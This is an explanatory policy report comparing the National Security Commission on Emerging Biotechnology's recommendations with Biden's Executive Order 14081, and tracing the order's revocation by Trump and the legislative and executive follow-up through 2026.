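# The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology and White House biotechnology policy from Biden to Trump

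## What is the commission, and what was the Biden White House doing about biotechnology at the same time?

Biotechnology uses living organisms, or parts of them, to make products such as human insulin, drought-tolerant crops and chemicals that otherwise come from oil. From 2022 to early 2025, two parts of the US government were working on national biotechnology policy. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a temporary advisory body in the legislative branch, studied the subject for Congress and drafted recommendations. President Joe Biden ran a separate programme through the federal agencies, based on the White House's *Executive Order 14081* (2022), to expand the "bioeconomy", meaning economic activity based on biological resources and biotechnology. The commission did all the research for its main report while Biden's order was in force, but published the report in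 April 2025, a few weeks after President Donald Trump revoked the order.

### The commission's mandate and members

Congress created the commission in December 2021, in section 1091 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2022 (the yearly law that sets Pentagon policy). The commission was modeled on the earlier National Security Commission on AI, according to *New Biotech Commission Issues Interim Report* (McKenzie, 2024).

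Section 1091, as posted by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2023), gives the commission the narrow purpose of examining how emerging biotechnology bears on the missions of the Department of Defense. But the list of subjects for review includes workforce training, ethics and data sharing, and it ends with anything else the commissioners consider relevant to national security. The commissioners used that latitude in their *Interim Report* (2023), which defines national security to include economic competitiveness, food and energy, and the first three bills they drafted mostly concerned farm biotechnology.

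The commission has 12 seats. The chair and the senior minority member of each chamber's Armed Services Committee each pick two people, one from Congress and one from outside it. The four party leaders in Congress pick one each. So each party fills six seats, whoever holds the majority. Members from outside Congress must be recognized experts in biotechnology or national security policy.

ExecutiveGov reported that the commission's first chair was Jason Kelly, chief executive of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, and its vice chair was Michelle Rozo, a former National Security Council official. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, became chair during 2024. The other members from Congress are Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Ro Khanna, both California Democrats, and Representative Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who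 co-chaired the AI commission, is also a member. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) listed 12 members in April 2025, but the commission's final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), lists 11, without Kelly.

Section 1091 requires federal agencies to give the commission "full and timely cooperation" in providing briefings and analysis, and to hand over information when its chair asks for it. Agencies don't have to follow its recommendations. Congress classed the commission as a legislative advisory committee and gave it no power over any agency's rules, budget or staff. It can't direct agencies as the president can or pass laws that bind them, but four of its members sit in Congress and can introduce its proposals as bills.

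### A timetable that kept slipping

Under the original text of section 1091, the commission had to send Congress an interim report by about January 2023 and a final report a year later. It missed both dates by a wide margin. By its own account, its last commissioners took their seats only in December 2022, and it held its first official meeting in April 2023.

In their interim report, dated December 2023, the commissioners promised a full report in December 2024 and expected the commission to close in June 2026. They finished their research in February 2025, after interviewing more than 1,800 people from over 30 countries, and issued the final report on April 8, 2025.

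Section 1091 originally ended the commission 18 months after its final report, which would have meant October 2026. The *BioTech Innovation and National Security Continuation Act*, a bill listed on the tracking site Bill Sponsor, proposed a fixed end date of December 31, 2026 instead and six more months to deliver the report. The December date now applies, which extends the commission by less than three months. Executive director Caitlin Frazer said in the September issue of the commission's *NSCEB Monthly Newsletter* (2026) that its authority from Congress expires on December 31.

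### What Biden ordered

Biden signed Executive Order 14081 on September 12, 2022, seven months before the commission first met, so the order can't have come from the commission's findings.

Biden put the national security adviser in charge of coordinating the work, in consultation with the president's economic policy adviser and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Most of the order assigns tasks to agencies, with deadlines counted in days.

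Five agencies had 180 days to report on what biotechnology research could do in their fields. Health and Human Services covered medicine, Energy covered climate change, Agriculture covered food and farming, Commerce covered supply chains, and the National Science Foundation covered basic science. OSTP then had 100 days to turn the reports into a plan. The White House budget office had to work out what agencies were already spending on biotechnology.

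OSTP had to identify which biological data sets (genetic sequences, for example) mattered most, where the gaps were, and what could go wrong if someone stole or altered the data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes federal technical standards, had to consider laboratory software when setting security standards for software the government buys.

Biomanufacturing means making products such as medicines, chemicals or materials with living cells or their components. In the part on biomanufacturing, Biden asked for a strategy to expand domestic capacity and reduce supply-chain risks from foreign adversaries. He also directed the Pentagon to encourage flexible factories that could make a wide range of materials for defence, and the Agriculture Department to plan for a secure supply of biomass, the plant and waste material that many of these processes consume.

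Agencies that had no programme for buying biobased products had a year to set one up. They also had to train their purchasing staff, report their spending each year, and "strive" to buy more by 2025. Biden also asked for a plan to coordinate federal workforce training programmes, with particular attention to historically Black and tribal colleges.

People had complained about biotechnology regulation for years. The United States has no single biotechnology law. Instead, three agencies apply older statutes under the 1986 Coordinated Framework, and their work overlaps. The commission's interim report gives the example of a virus-resistant tomato, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews as food, the Agriculture Department as a possible risk to other plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as a pesticide. Biden told the three agencies to identify gaps and ambiguities,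 explain the system in plain language, and produce a timetable for reform. He did not merge their roles, and he could not have rewritten the statutes they apply.

Two parts of the order dealt with risks. The Department of Health and Human Services had to launch an initiative on biosafety (preventing accidents) and biosecurity (preventing deliberate misuse) and, with Homeland Security, write a plan within 180 days. The director of national intelligence had to prepare classified assessments of how foreign adversaries might use biotechnology or acquire American technology and data. The order did not require screening of purchases of made-to-order DNA, an issue Biden took up a year later in his order on AI.

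### Why the form of the programme mattered

An executive order is a president's written instructions to federal agencies. A president can use one to have the Agriculture Department write a plan, but not to appropriate money to carry it out. Under its closing section, Executive Order 14081 is subject to existing law and to whatever funds Congress provides, and it creates no rights that a private party could enforce in court.

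An executive order is also easy to undo. Trump revoked Biden's on March 14, 2025, along with 18 other executive actions, as Bergeson and Hutton (2025) reported in *President Trump Revokes 2022 EO on Advancing Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing*. He didn't need a vote in Congress. A statute, by contrast, binds agencies until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. The commission itself rests on a statute, and so do several of its early proposals. According to the commission's *2024 End of Year Update* (2024), the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 included its proposal that the Pentagon publish a biotechnology roadmap every year, so that requirement did not depend on Biden's order.

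### What the agencies delivered

The best-known product was *Bold Goals for U.S. Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing*, which OSTP published in March 2023 from the five agencies' research reports. Two of its targets were set for 2028, five years away: sequencing the genomes of a million microbial species, and having the capacity to make at least a quarter of the active ingredients for small-molecule drugs (the kind in most pills) with synthetic biology and biomanufacturing. Two more were set for 2043: meeting at least 30 percent of US demand for chemicals through biomanufacturing, and developing recyclable, biobased polymers that could displace more than 90 percent of today's plastics. The targets were directions for research and investment, and OSTP could not make chemical companies meet them. The 2043 targets also needed support from several future presidents.

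The other documents came out between December 2022 and November 2024. The table compares the order's deadlines with the delivery dates that OSTP's Sarah Glaven (2024) listed in *The White House Advances Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing Leadership*. The date in the last row comes from the White House (2024).

| Product | Due | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Common vocabulary for the bioeconomy (NIST) | December 2022 | December 2022 |
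| Report by the president's science advisers | March 2023 | December 2022 |
| Research goals (OSTP and five agencies) | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| Study on measuring the bioeconomy (Commerce) | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| Workforce plan | March 2023 | June 2023 |
| Biological data plan | May 2023 | December 2023 |
| Plain-language guide to regulation | about June 2023 | November 2023 |
| Biomass supply plan (Agriculture) | September 2023 | March 2024 |
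| Domestic biomanufacturing strategy | March 2023 | November 2024 |

The last row matters most, because expanding domestic production was arguably the centre of the programme. The strategy for it arrived 20 months late, after the 2024 election. It offered 11 actions that policymakers "could consider", and the officials who received it had about two months left in office.

In March 2023 the White House (2023) described the biosafety and biosecurity plan as still in development, and its November 2024 list of completed actions doesn't include the plan. The departments may have written one, but the list includes items as minor as a short training video for purchasing staff, so a finished plan would probably have been on it. The list also omits the intelligence assessments, but those were classified, so their absence means little.

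In March 2024 the White House created the National Bioeconomy Board, a coordinating body that the order had not mentioned. OSTP, the Commerce Department and the Defense Department co-chaired it, and nine other departments and agencies had seats, including Energy, Agriculture, State and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Board was to work with public and private partners to advance the economy, national security and public welfare through biotechnology, and to lead the remaining work under the order. In June its members met with biotechnology companies and nonprofits. By November the White House was suggesting that agencies use the Board to prioritize among the 11 biomanufacturing actions.

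It is hard to tell how much money the order moved, because none of the White House's figures isolates its effect. In November 2024 the White House put federal investment since the signing at more than $3.5 billion, up from $2.7 billion, without explaining what period either number covered. It also claimed $46 billion in public and private biomanufacturing projects, but that total starts with Biden's inauguration, 20 months before the order. Five months earlier, *Biden-Harris Administration's Actions to Advance American Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing* (2024) had put the total at $29 billion. The White House credited the June total to Biden's commitment to clean energy and the November total to his commitment to the bioeconomy. Some of the money surely came from the large spending laws of 2021 and 2022, which Glaven described as the foundation of the strategy.

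In 2022 the Pentagon announced $1 billion over five years for domestic biomanufacturing infrastructure, and Biden's fiscal 2024 budget request included $200 million toward new capacity.

### Contact between the two efforts

The commission's work most visibly overlapped with Biden's programme when commissioners in effect lobbied for that Pentagon money, which was part of his budget. The $200 million was to come through the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government pay for industrial capacity it needs for defence. In October 2023 commissioners asked the appropriations committees to put as much money as possible into the act's account, for which both committees had proposed less than Biden wanted. On November 30 the commissioners wrote to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, urging him to protect biomanufacturing whatever the final sum.

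They had tried something similar in September, when they wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo asking her to favour biotechnology in a competition for regional "Tech Hubs". A month later her department named 31 hubs, 11 of them related to biotechnology. The commission reported the two events side by side, but biotechnology was already one of the programme's focus areas, so the timing doesn't show that the letter changed a decision.

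Commission staff also consulted the people running Biden's programme, and by November 2023 they had been in touch with about 60 government bodies, including OSTP, the National Security Council and the White House budget office. In the interim report, the commissioners credited Biden's order with helping to create "fresh momentum" and listed what it had produced in an appendix. But they still found the regulatory system too fragmented and saw no single agency with clear responsibility for a national strategy.

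The White House launched the National Bioeconomy Board about three months later. Glaven presented the Board as part of carrying out the order. She did not mention the commission, which had no seat on the Board, and nothing in her announcement suggests that the Board was a reply to the commission. The documented contact between the two efforts was consultation and letters, and there is no sign of joint work.

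One person, vice chair Michelle Rozo, linked the commission to the White House. She was director of technology and national security at the National Security Council from 2021 to 2022, and before that the Pentagon's principal director for biotechnology, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Michelle Rozo Bio* (2024). At the council she advised the president and the national security adviser, whom Biden put in charge of the order, on biotechnology policy. She presumably knew the programme well, but that isn't evidence that she drafted the order or that the commission took its agenda from it.

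## How do the commission's recommendations compare with Biden's biotechnology order?

The commission's final report covers nearly every subject in Biden's order, from regulation to workforce training. The biggest difference is that Biden instructed agencies, while the commissioners asked Congress for money, new institutions and changes to the law, most of which no president can supply alone. They also based their case on competition with China, whereas Biden had wanted biotechnology to serve climate goals too.

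### The report's price and diagnosis

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology sorted its 49 recommendations into six "pillars": national coordination, private industry, defence, research, workforce and allies. The commission addressed all 49 to Congress, using "must" for its 18 top priorities and "should" for the rest. The commissioners approved the report unanimously.

The commission's main request is for at least $15 billion over five years. The items in its cost table add up to $15.142 billion, almost two-thirds of it for the research pillar. One research programme, meant to make the engineering of living things predictable, accounts for $5 billion. The total is only a rough guide to the plan's cost. The commissioners entered $0 for restoring an immediate tax deduction for research spending, which leaves out the lost tax revenue, but they counted all $1.065 billion of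 a proposed technology investment fund, though they would reserve only about 30 percent of it for biotechnology.

The commissioners argued that China has treated biotechnology as a strategic priority for 20 years while Washington has run "a jumble of strategies, investments, and committees". A little over a year earlier, they had judged the United States to be ahead. Now they saw it falling behind in key areas and said the government had three years to act, although in their first chapter they still credited the United States with the global lead.

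In section 1.1 of their report, the commissioners complain that earlier attempts at federal coordination never "designated a senior official" to oversee and champion biotechnology. The section's text mentions neither Executive Order 14081 nor the National Bioeconomy Board. If they meant to include Biden's order, the complaint is only partly fair. Biden put his national security adviser, a very senior official, in charge of coordination. But the adviser also has to handle other national security matters, and the order created no senior post devoted to biotechnology.

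Elsewhere, the commissioners cite one product of the order, the biosafety and biosecurity plan that the health and homeland security departments announced in December 2024, about 21 months late. They treat it as another case of fragmentation because each agency would carry out its own part of the plan.

### The two programmes subject by subject

| Subject | What Biden ordered | What the commission wants from Congress | Effect on Biden's approach |
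|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | National security adviser coordinates the agencies | A new White House office, and a senior biotechnology official in each agency | Replaces it |
| Regulation | Three agencies find gaps, explain the rules and plan reforms | Amended statutes and exemptions for familiar products | Strengthens it |
| Scale-up plants | A strategy for domestic capacity | $800 million for a network of shared plants | Strengthens it |
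| Biological data | A plan covering key data sets, gaps and security risks | $700 million for a data portal and $890 million for data standards | Strengthens it |
| Workforce | A plan to coordinate federal training programmes | $50 million to train federal staff and $175 million for biomanufacturing training | Continues it, with money |
| Allies | Cooperation with foreign partners on research and regulation | $300 million through a State Department technology fund | Continues it, with money |

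The commission's proposals on regulation most clearly required Congress, because an executive order cannot give agencies new legal authority. In 2020 the Agriculture Department exempted some genetically engineered organisms from review, but a federal court threw out the rule in 2024. The commissioners concluded that agencies lack the legal authority to ease review of products they already understand. Regulators have approved a non-browning apple, for example, but a non-browning pear would probably face the same long review. The commissioners want Congress to amend laws such as the Plant Protection Act so that regulators can exempt or fast-track products that could have arisen naturally or through conventional methods.

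The scale-up plants would serve companies that have a promising microbe but must prove that their process works in large tanks before investors will pay for a commercial plant. Each scale-up plant costs $100 million to $200 million, and young American companies mostly use foreign ones. The commissioners want the Energy and Commerce departments to build plants that companies could pay to use, modeled on one in Ghent, Belgium, that runs mainly on user fees. At those prices, $800 million would build four to eight plants, and fewer once the Energy Department's existing facilities received their share.

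The commission would go beyond planning for biological data and impose requirements. The Energy Department would build a "Web of Biological Data", a single entry point to federally funded data sets in compatible formats. NIST would spend two years defining what makes biological data ready for use in AI models. Researchers who produce large data sets with federal money would then have to make their data meet that definition, with some exemptions.

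The commissioners went further on government purchasing than Biden's instruction to "strive" to buy more biobased products. They want the Defense, Energy and Health departments to sign contracts that companies could show to investors. Some contracts would commit the government to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if a company can make it at scale, and others would commit it to repeat orders of an existing product. The cost table allows $400 million for this.

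The last two rows of the table show smaller changes. The commissioners want standard credentials for workers, so that an employer in one state can tell what a technician learned in another. For work with allies, they would extend to biotechnology a fund that Congress created in 2022 for telecommunications and semiconductors.

### How the coordination office would work

The commission's first recommendation is a National Biotechnology Coordination Office, which the commission's four members from Congress put into a bill. Young and Padilla sponsored the Senate version, S. 1387, and Bice and Khanna sponsored the House version, H.R. 2756. According to the commission's fact sheet, *The National Biotechnology Initiative Act (NBIA)*, the bill covers three recommendations: the office, a senior biotechnology official in each agency, and simpler regulation.

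The U.S. Senate's *National Biotechnology Initiative Act of 2025* (2025) would give the president 180 days to set up the office inside the Executive Office of the President and appoint its director, who would be the president's principal adviser on biotechnology. Neither the report nor the bill calls for Senate confirmation, so the president could fill the post quickly, but the director would lack the independent standing that a Senate vote can give.

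The bill and the report differ on the director's role in the budget. The commissioners wanted the director to also serve as a principal assistant director at the White House budget office, where officials settle agencies' budget requests, and to oversee biotechnology spending across the government. The bill provides only that the director "may" advise the head of the budget office on tracking and adjusting that spending. This looks like a real loss of power, because an agency can ignore a coordinator's advice more easily than a budget official's.

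In the report, the office's duties include:

- writing a national strategy and guiding long-term research
- assessing what new biotechnologies mean for national security
- simplifying regulation, under a deputy director
- building partnerships with industry and universities
- finding gaps in the federal workforce's skills
- running a public website, biotech.gov

The bill adds biological data, biosafety and international work to the list. The regulatory agencies would keep their legal powers. The office would negotiate agreements among them on which agency reviews what for each type of product, and how long the reviews should take. If the agencies couldn't agree in time, the head of the budget office would take over the negotiation and oversee any changes to rules or guidance.

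But the bill leaves out the changes the commissioners had requested to the Plant Protection Act and similar laws. The office could help agencies stop duplicating each other's work. It would have a harder time getting them to exempt familiar products, because the commissioners themselves complained that the agencies lack the authority to do so.

The director would work with a committee of officials at the assistant secretary level, one from each of 13 named departments and agencies. OSTP, which handled much of the work under Biden's order, isn't among the 13, though the director could add it. The committee's three co-chairs would be the director and two members elected by the others. Biden's National Bioeconomy Board also had three co-chairs, so the bill keeps some of the divided leadership that the commissioners criticized.

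The report's cost table gives the office $32 million over five years. The U.S. Senate bill would authorize $132 million for fiscal 2026 to 2030 through the National Science Foundation, which would hire and pay the staff. The actual increase is probably smaller than the difference between these figures, because the bill also covers simplifying regulation, for which the report lists another $100 million. The report's two sums total exactly $132 million.

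Each year the director and the committee would send Congress an inventory of federal biotechnology activities and spending, with plans for the next year. A national strategy would be due within two years of enactment and at least every five years after that. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would begin reviewing the new office after three years. After 20 years the new office would shrink to a secretariat for the committee.

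### Sustainability and China

Sustainability was one aim of Biden's order, whose full title ends with "a Sustainable, Safe, and Secure American Bioeconomy". The same aim appears in the climate research he ordered and in the *Bold Goals* for chemicals and plastics. The commissioners define national security broadly but don't include climate. They mention environmental benefits mostly as selling points for particular products, such as detergent ingredients that cut greenhouse gas emissions by half or more.

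The commission's stated strategy is to speed up American innovation and slow China down. Biden's order also addressed foreign rivals, through intelligence assessments and concern about supply chains, but it focused mostly on building up American capacity. It had no counterpart to several of the restrictions the commission proposed on business with China. Part of the difference comes from the commission's mandate, since Congress had asked it about national security.

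Recommendation 2.5b would bar companies that work with the Defense, Energy and Health departments or the intelligence agencies from using certain Chinese biotechnology suppliers. The ban would cover suppliers on existing Pentagon and Commerce Department lists, plus any the president designates. The commissioners worry most about WuXi AppTec, a Chinese contractor that makes ingredients for widely used drugs. They cite an industry survey in which 79 percent of American biopharmaceutical companies relied on WuXi or other Chinese firms for some part of their manufacturing.

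American firms' dependence on WuXi would also make a ban expensive. The commissioners report that the firms would need at least eight years to replace its services. They would give companies an "appropriate" time to switch but don't specify how long. Their cost table shows $0 for this recommendation because companies and their customers would bear the expense.

Recommendation 3.3a concerns American investment in Chinese biotechnology. Its closest precedent is a different Biden order, from August 2023, which told the Treasury to restrict or monitor some investments in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The commissioners want Congress to add biotechnology to that list. The recommendation's title describes rules to ensure that American capital doesn't support risky Chinese work, but the first step would only require investors to notify the Treasury of relevant deals. After a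 year, the Treasury would report to Congress to inform any later screening or bans.

The commissioners wanted private investors to pay most of the cost. The proposed $1.065 billion fund would be part of the Commerce Department, but a manager from outside government would choose which companies to invest in. The commissioners hoped its early investments would attract private money to technologies that investors considered too risky. The Pentagon would also get $762 million to help companies build commercial plants for products such as rocket propellant and jet fuel. An existing Pentagon programme had already given 34 companies more than $60 million to plan such plants.

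### Would an office created by law last longer?

Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14081 is the best argument for creating the coordination office by statute. If the office had existed in law in March 2025, he couldn't have abolished it by executive order. The office proposed in the bill would probably survive a change of president. The bill provides for it for 20 years, the length of five presidential terms, and requires recurring reports that would let Congress notice if a president neglected it.

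The office's policies might not last beyond one administration, because each new president could choose a new director, who would write the next strategy with officials from that administration. A president who cared little about biotechnology could leave the post empty or appoint someone without influence, and the bill sets no penalty for either.

The other problem is money. When Congress authorizes $132 million, it permits later spending but must still provide the money through separate appropriations. The commissioners themselves recall that in 1995 Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which it had established to study new technologies for its members. Even appropriated money can be delayed. Congress provided $400 million in fiscal 2023 and 2024 for BioMADE, a Pentagon-backed manufacturing partnership, to develop a network of shared plants. In December 2024, a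 question about how to interpret the law was still preventing BioMADE from building the first plant, in Minnesota.

The commissioners accept that staff shortages would keep delaying products even under a simpler, better coordinated system. The Agriculture Department's biotechnology regulators received 43 requests for review in 2023, compared with an average of 4.5 a year over the previous three decades. Experts told the commission that the FDA had nine people working on the safety of foods from engineered plants and microbes. The commission asked for a separate $270 million to prepare the regulators for new products, but the bill to create the office doesn't include it.

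## How did the commission make its case to the second Trump administration, and what followed?

The commissioners presented biotechnology to the second Trump administration as a race with China that American companies could win if the government helped them. By the commission's count, 25 of its 49 recommendations had become law at least in part by August 2026, many of them through defence legislation. Some White House initiatives resembled other recommendations. But Congress still hadn't created the coordination office, the commission's first recommendation.

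### What Trump revoked

Trump revoked Biden's biotechnology order on March 14, 2025, through *Executive Order 14236* (2025). The order lists 18 of Biden's actions, although the White House counted 19 in its announcement. Most were unrelated to biotechnology, including a minimum wage for federal contractors and several findings that let the government support production of solar panels and heat pumps under the Defense Production Act.

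The order gives one general reason for all the rescissions, to "restore common sense to the Federal Government". In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Rescinds Additional Harmful Biden Executive Actions* (2025), the White House accused Biden of steering federal resources into "radical biotech and biomanufacturing initiatives under the guise of environmental policy", without giving an example of a radical project. Climate was one of Biden's aims, but his order also dealt with medicine, military supply chains, regulation and foreign threats, so the accusation fits only part of it.

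After the revocation, agencies were no longer under Biden's order to buy more biobased products or produce a timetable for regulatory reform, and the national security adviser no longer had to coordinate them. The National Bioeconomy Board was supposed to lead the remaining work under the order, which was no longer in force. *Bold Goals* and the other plans still existed as documents, but no presidential order backed them.

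The revocation left laws and funding from Congress in place, because section 3 of Trump's order preserves any authority that agencies hold by statute. The Pentagon still had to publish its yearly biotechnology roadmap. The revocation also didn't affect the $400 million that Congress had provided for BioMADE's shared plants or the biotechnology provisions of a 2022 research law (Public Law 117-167).

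The commission published its report three and a half weeks later. It had finished its research in February, so the report was probably not a response to the revocation.

### The pitch to the new administration

In the report, the commissioners called the 2025 change of president an opportunity, and much of their language suited the new administration. They described their spending request as a way to "unleash more private capital", according to BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025). They also asked readers to imagine that researchers in Shanghai cure cancer, Beijing withholds the drug during a crisis over Taiwan, and Americans respond by demanding that Washington abandon the island.

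BioCentury objected that the commission treated biotechnology as a zero-sum game and wanted to cut business and academic ties with China. The commissioners had been making the China argument since before Trump returned to office. Congress had asked them about national security in 2021, and in 2024 Rozo and other commissioners endorsed the Biosecure Act, a bill to restrict federal contractors' use of certain Chinese biotechnology companies.

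Rozo made a somewhat different case to the industry at a convention in Boston in June 2025. She said the contest was about who controls the intellectual property, infrastructure and supply chains, "not about where medicines are made", according to Bio.News' *Biotech and national security*. By then the commission had approached more than 200 congressional offices and the 19 committees with a say over its recommendations.

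Later the commission talked more about factories. In its March 2026 newsletter, it praised Manus, a company that had reopened a defunct plant in Augusta, Georgia, and hired back dozens of workers. It presented the plant as proof that biomanufacturing could "reshore critical manufacturing jobs". This argument was closer to Trump's language on industry than Rozo's earlier argument about control.

The commission continued to argue for lighter regulation. In a later paper, it described the American system as "built on laws that predate biotechnology", according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. But the commissioners also wanted more money for the regulators, since faster reviews require staff.

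Young's warnings became more pessimistic over the same months. In October 2025 he wrote a column with John Crowley, head of the industry group BIO, calling for "American dominance in biotechnology". The column said that America "still leads the world" but that China was catching up fast (Young and Crowley 2025, *Republican Senator*). Four months later Young and Rozo wrote in a letter that the United States was losing the race and that China was moving faster than they had expected. The letter gave no measurement to show that China had taken the lead.

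### Cuts to the agencies that would do the work

In April 2025, BioCentury questioned how the commission's plan fitted with the president's policies. The commission had finished its report before the administration froze billions of dollars in research funding at elite universities, cut deeply into the National Institutes of Health's own laboratories and pushed a quarter of the FDA's staff out of government. The commissioners had assumed that the research system needed more money and better coordination, but by the time they published, the president was shrinking it.

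Young gave a partial answer that October, reported in Nextgov/FCW's *Congressional commission to deliver national biotechnology research recommendations*. He found it "peculiar" that the country would not keep investing robustly in science, and said it should "double down". But he also said that supporters of research had to respect concerns about waste and about "projects that are hard to defend", and he promised to send the administration papers on "a reworked, more efficient research enterprise". The article doesn't report him asking the White House to reverse any particular cut. He had good reason to be careful, because he was a Republican senator who needed the president's signature on his bills.

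The first paper, *The Future of Science*, came out on November 25. In it, the commission reported "clear warning signs that the United States is losing its innovation edge" (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *NSCEB Publishes Paper on Accelerating American Innovation*). The commission presented the paper as observations that might support later recommendations, which made it less forceful than the April report.

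The budget fight continued anyway. By February 2026, Congress had passed 11 of 12 spending bills for the fiscal year. The Science Coalition (2026), a group that lobbies for university research, welcomed this as an important step for the science agencies. In April, Trump again proposed large cuts for fiscal 2027, and The Science Coalition warned that they would undermine American leadership in biotechnology, among other fields.

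Money from Congress doesn't always reach laboratories, either. In a letter reported by the American Institute of Physics, the American Association for the Advancement of Science described a 30 percent drop in staff at the National Science Foundation (NSF) and a 59 percent fall in its spending between 2025 and 2026. The commission's plans depend heavily on the NSF, which would also employ the coordination office's staff.

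### The commission's own count

As of January 1, 2026, members of Congress had taken legislative action on 32 provisions that reflected the commission's recommendations, according to Young and Rozo's tally in the commission's *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026). Of these, 21 had become law, and the commission listed the other 11 as pending. Young and Rozo also credited the White House with executive action on nine recommendations.

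The commission updated the figures in its newsletters during 2026:

| Date | Provisions signed into law | Recommendations with legislative action | Recommendations with executive action |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | 21 | Not given | 9 |
| April 1 | 25 | 34 | 9 |
| May 1 | 26 | 35 | Not given |
| August 1 | 26 | 40 | Not given |

The figures are easy to misread because the commission counts a provision if it reflects a recommendation "in full or in part", and puts a recommendation in the third column once a committee or a sponsor has acted on it. The commission also counts laws that would probably have passed without it. In March, for example, it claimed that a bill to renew the government's long-running research grants for small businesses matched its recommendations.

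A large part of the total comes from the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. It includes a version of the Biosecure Act, which bars companies from federal contracts, grants and loans if they work with designated Chinese biotechnology companies, according to the California trade group Biocom, and gives the White House budget office a year to publish the list. The commission had asked for such a law in its April 2025 report, but the bill was older than the report and had already failed once.

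The evidence of the commission's influence is stronger for a smaller measure, an amendment the House added to the same bill requiring the Pentagon to train its personnel in biotechnology. Representative Chrissy Houlahan led the amendment, which Pandora Report (2025), a biodefence newsletter, described as informed by the commission's findings.

### Laboratories and data in the AI Action Plan

Young and Rozo say in their letter that the White House acted on nine recommendations, but they do not name them. The obvious place to look is *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released in July 2025, three months after the commission's report. Axios noted soon afterwards that four bills Young was preparing from the report "mirror" parts of the plan. Three of the matches concern research.

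The first is cloud laboratories, where robots and technicians run experiments that researchers order remotely. Young and Senator Andy Kim introduced a bill to create a national network of them, and about a week later the NSF announced up to $100 million for such a network. An agency can't plan a programme of that size in a week, so the NSF must have started before the bill appeared. The White House's idea is also broader than the commission's. According to Hujber, the White House recommends such laboratories for engineering, materials science, chemistry and neuroscience as well as biology.

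The second is data. The White House wants to build the world's largest and best collection of scientific data for AI, with a secure portal, run through the NSF, to restricted federal data. The commission's "Web of Biological Data" would cover only biology, and the Energy Department would run it. The two proposals share a purpose, but the administration could build its portal without building the commission's system. A year later, Congress had barely started on the commission's version. Members introduced the Web of Biological Data Act in June 2026, according to the commission.

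The third match is the most suggestive, because the idea is unusual and the White House published it soon after the commission did. In the plan, the White House told agencies to "explore the creation of a whole-genome sequencing program for life on federal lands". The commission wanted almost exactly that, and Young planned to start with the national parks.

The resemblance doesn't prove that the White House took the idea from the commission. The public sent more than 10,000 comments on the plan, according to the House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026), and any of them could have proposed something similar. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* found that another part of the plan, on state regulation, closely followed what several large companies had asked for. Large-scale sequencing was also one of Biden's *Bold Goals*. The commission may well have supplied the federal-lands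 idea, but showing that would require a draft, an email or a statement from someone who wrote the plan.

"Executive action" can also have little practical effect. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* found progress on most of the plan's 103 recommendations, but much of the delivery was unfinished. An instruction to "explore" a sequencing programme can count as progress long before anyone collects a sample.

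### The Genesis Mission

Trump signed *Executive Order 14363* (2025) on November 24, launching the Genesis Mission, an effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI. According to Mondaq's *NSCEB Publishes Paper on Accelerating American Innovation*, the commission said the order aligned with four of its April recommendations. It compared the order's "American Science and Security Platform" with its own Web of Biological Data, and saw three more matches with its proposals for Energy Department biotechnology centres and large research challenges. If the commission counted all four separately, this order would account for almost half of the nine.

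The commission said the order also aligned with its new *Future of Science* paper, which it released the day after Trump signed. The paper was published too late to shape the order, but Young had promised to deliver the findings to the administration, and officials may have seen them earlier. The April recommendations were published early enough to influence the order. But Trump traced the mission in the order to his earlier executive orders and the AI Action Plan, and the platform serves science in general.

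The commission has reasoned the same way about China. In June 2026 it published an analysis of how the Chinese government was using strategies that the commission had set out for the United States. But the commissioners themselves say that China's biotechnology push began long before their report. Governments that want a biotechnology industry tend to fund research, build plants and collect data, and they can arrive at these policies independently.

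On October 22, 2026, the Treasury issued a rule on American investment abroad that includes biotechnology, and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology announced that the department had acted on its recommendation. The rule closely matches the commission's request to add biotechnology to the list of technologies under such rules, though the commission had addressed that request to Congress.

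### The coordination office

The National Biotechnology Initiative Act, which would create the coordination office, has made much less progress. Its sponsors tried to attach it to the annual defense bill.

Representative Bice made the first attempt in August 2025 with *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Bice, 2025), which proposed adding the whole initiative to the House version. It had the same five-year budget as the Senate bill, including $22 million for the first year. The House Rules Committee decides which of these amendments reach a vote. Hers evidently didn't become law, because the House BIOTech Caucus, which she co-chairs with Houlahan, was endorsing the original bill in March 2026, and she tried again in June.

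Bice's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* offered a reduced version. It cut the participating agencies from 13 to eight and had no clause letting the director add others. It removed the director of national intelligence, the US trade representative and the departments of State, Homeland Security and the Interior. It kept the three main regulators, so the office could still try to simplify reviews. The office would also keep its duties on foreign investment and national security, but its committee would not include the State Department or the intelligence agencies.

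The new version also attached the initiative to the 2022 research law, which remained in force after Trump's revocation. The staffing section no longer authorized any money, though the NSF would still have to hire the employees. This probably made the proposal easier to accept but the office weaker.

Bice's original first-year budget figure for an office covering a single field of technology was almost three times the budget of OSTP, the existing White House science office. OSTP has a budget of $8 million and 33 positions, according to the House Science Committee's *Kratsios Budget Hearing Charter* (2026).

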